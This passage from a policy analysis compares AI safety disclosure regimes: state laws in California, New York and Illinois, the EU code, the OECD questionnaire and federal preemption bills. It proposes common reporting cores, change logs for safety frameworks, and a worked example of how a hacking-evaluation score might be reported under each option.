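Bogen and colleagues recommend something similar for the Hiroshima reports, with accessible summaries for general readers and technical annexes for experts. They also suggest a stable set of core questions and separate modules that the OECD can update. Stable questions would make it easier to tell whether a company's answers became vaguer from year to year.

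The main danger of a common document is that companies would move awkward facts from its public core to a confidential annex. The document would then save them work but make disclosure worse. To prevent this, regulators would have to agree on which facts belong in the core, which is harder than agreeing on headings.

### Questions that require facts

California's law leaves developers much room to be vague. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company can do this truthfully without giving any test results.

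Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to set minimum expectations for answers that tend to be vague. Besides answering directly and explaining any links, a company describing its risk management might have to cover:

- how it decides which risks matter most;
- whether its safety teams are independent of its product teams;
- who makes decisions in high-risk situations;
- what oversight the board provides;
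- at what stages it identifies risks and approves a release.

They also recommend that the OECD publish short examples of good answers and ask companies for more numbers. Companies would say which measures they already use and which they plan to use. If an outsider has audited any part of a report, the company would name the auditor and give the audit's date and findings.

Test results help only if readers know what the tests measured. A company could report that its model failed 90 percent of its biological weapons tests, but this would mean little if the questions were impossibly hard or the testers had barely tried to draw out the model's abilities. The EU code therefore requires companies to report their methods along with their results. Signatories must explain how they scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model received and produced.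 Random selection keeps companies from choosing their five most reassuring examples.

More demanding questions could discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme, and the OECD designed version 2.0 of its questionnaire to broaden participation. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and note that companies may resist being compared more easily if that would expose their weaknesses. When they wrote, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force behind the Hiroshima questionnaire had filed a report. A legal duty avoids this problem because companies can't opt out of the harder questions.

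A bill introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in May would go beyond minimum disclosures by requiring the state's regulator to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. The regulator would have to consider industry practice, international standards and other jurisdictions' laws. The standards would address inadequate safeguards, which better disclosure questions can't do because a company can answer them fully without improving its safeguards.

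### A list of every change

Readers also need to know how a safety framework has changed. California requires developers to justify material changes, and the EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why the company updated its framework. Zhu points out that a general statement can satisfy both requirements, such as Google DeepMind's statement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

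Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Google DeepMind's entry might have read: "We removed the example of progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate from the automated research threshold. This weakens the commitment because the threshold is now less precise."

A marked-up copy of the old text would show readers every change, but they could not always tell what a change meant. In the copy that Zhu checked, the direction of two of the five material changes was unclear. A company could also hide an important deletion among hundreds of minor edits.

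Labelling a change as strengthening or weakening a commitment would cause the most arguments. Some changes do both in different respects, and a company would be tempted to call these clarifications. A regulator could require the company to list the two effects separately. A plainly false label might also break California's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

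The extra work would be modest. Zhu counted 86 material changes in Anthropic's February 2026 revision, and the company's 14,000-word account was long enough for over 160 words on each.

Readers would need the old text to check such a list, and California's law does not require companies to keep earlier versions online. In Europe, signatories already send the AI Office every framework update within five business days, so the office could compare the versions itself without a new law.

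### A single national standard

Supporters of a federal law argue that companies should not have to follow a different set of rules in each state. The law firm analysis *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's act "another unique state standard", citing its shorter deadline for incident reports. CSIS argues that Congress could reduce the burden on companies by using the measures the states already share as a blueprint.

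The Trump administration has pushed for federal policy to override state AI laws. Its December 2025 executive order directs agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, including those on AI development. Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws in 2025 but dropped it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would set rules similar to the states' and override state laws on AI development for three years.

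One system card can already satisfy all three states, so a single law would save large developers less work on the reports themselves than the word "patchwork" suggests. Companies have more reason to worry about future rules, because New York's regulator can add reporting requirements and other states may pass their own laws.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed making California's law the national model. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it argued that federal agencies should have the power to set and enforce formal standards, and that California's law was hard to update. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

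ARI contrasted California's law with New York's bill, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks. Four months later, New York replaced those provisions with California's approach. The change supports ARI's concern that weak rules can spread, but it also shows that leaving regulation to the states does not guarantee stronger rules.

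An override could also stop states from improving on the common text. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, a month after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. If Congress had already passed a three-year override, Illinois might not have been able to enforce that requirement.

By early December 2026, the main bills in Congress had moved away from overriding state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which has become law. All three would leave stronger state laws in place and set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators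 inside AI companies.

Any of these could increase the number of reports. California and New York could accept a federal incident report in place of a state one, but their equivalence clauses do not extend to frameworks or transparency reports. Unless legislators widened those clauses, a developer would have to satisfy the new federal regulator as well as the states. Requiring approval before release could still improve the reports, because a vague answer might delay the product, as it can for a new medicine.

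### One test result under each option

Suppose a company gives a new model 40 hacking challenges that would each take a typical human expert about eight hours. METR's August 2025 template suggests a threshold for models that can solve such challenges half the time, so the company sets its threshold at 20 solved challenges. The new model solves 18, and its predecessor solved 10.

| Option | What the company must report | Who is sure to see the score of 18 |
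|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | A summary of the result, perhaps only "below our threshold" | Nobody outside the company |
| Current EU code | The score, the methods and at least five random samples | AI Office |
| California accepts EU compliance, as OpenAI proposed | What the EU requires | AI Office; the public might not even get the summary |
| Equivalent federal incident rules | Nothing new, since a test result is not an incident | Nobody new |
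| Common core with annexes | The score and threshold in the core; samples in the EU annex | Public and all regulators |
| Bogen and colleagues' recommendations | A direct answer, ideally with the score and any outside audit | Public, if the form requires the number |
| Zhu's list of changes | Any change to the threshold, but not the score | Nobody new |
| Federal law copied from California's | The same summary as now | Nobody outside the company |
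| Federal approval before release | Whatever the regulator needs for its decision | Probably the regulator |

A developer could truthfully describe both models as "below our threshold", but this would hide the score's rise from 10 to 18 and the fact that two more solved challenges would have triggered stronger safeguards. Publishing the score would help an attacker little, although publishing the challenges and the model's solutions might help more.

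The score alone could also mislead. If the company later raised its threshold to 24 and its next model solved 22, it could again report a result below the threshold. Readers would need Zhu's list to see that the company had moved the threshold, and the published score to see that the model had crossed the old one.

### The case for keeping some overlap

If all regulators used a single form and its designers overlooked a danger, every company could leave that danger out and every regulator would miss it. Separate regimes provide some protection because their regulators have different concerns. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, which California's list of catastrophic risks omits, while California receives regular summaries about models that companies use internally.

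How well overlapping regimes protect against omitted questions depends on how different the regimes are. If three groups design forms independently, and each form has a one-in-five chance of omitting a question that later proves important, the chance that all three omit it is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 125. If two of the groups copy the first one's form, the chance remains one in five. Real regimes fall between these two cases because many of the same experts and companies advised on several of them.

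California, New York and Illinois require almost the same framework topics and model facts, so sending one report to all three would lose very little information. Merging the EU's requirements with theirs would lose more. Regulators can also each receive a report without requiring their own form. New York, for example, requires copies of federal incident reports. Its regulator may also share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies.

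Readers can also spot an omission by comparing two accounts of the same test. METR could tell that Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" left out something important because it had seen the private version. The AI Office can make similar comparisons because it receives unredacted model reports and can read Californian transparency reports online. California's officials cannot do so unless someone sends them the European report.

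The other objection is that negotiations over a common form tend to settle on the weakest requirements. CSIS suggests that the final version of California's law had a "lock-in effect": once it became the benchmark, other bills moved towards its narrower disclosure duties. Companies have an interest in this outcome, and New York's bill fits the pattern, having lost its audit requirement and release ban.

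Illinois is the best counterexample. It adopted the same basic text as California and New York, then added the yearly audit that New York had dropped a few months earlier. The common wording may have helped, since legislators could concentrate on the audit instead of drafting an entire law. For other states to add requirements in the same way, a harmonised standard has to be a minimum that states and regulators can exceed. Companies would still face some differences between regimes, but they could reuse their answers wherever the requirements were the same.
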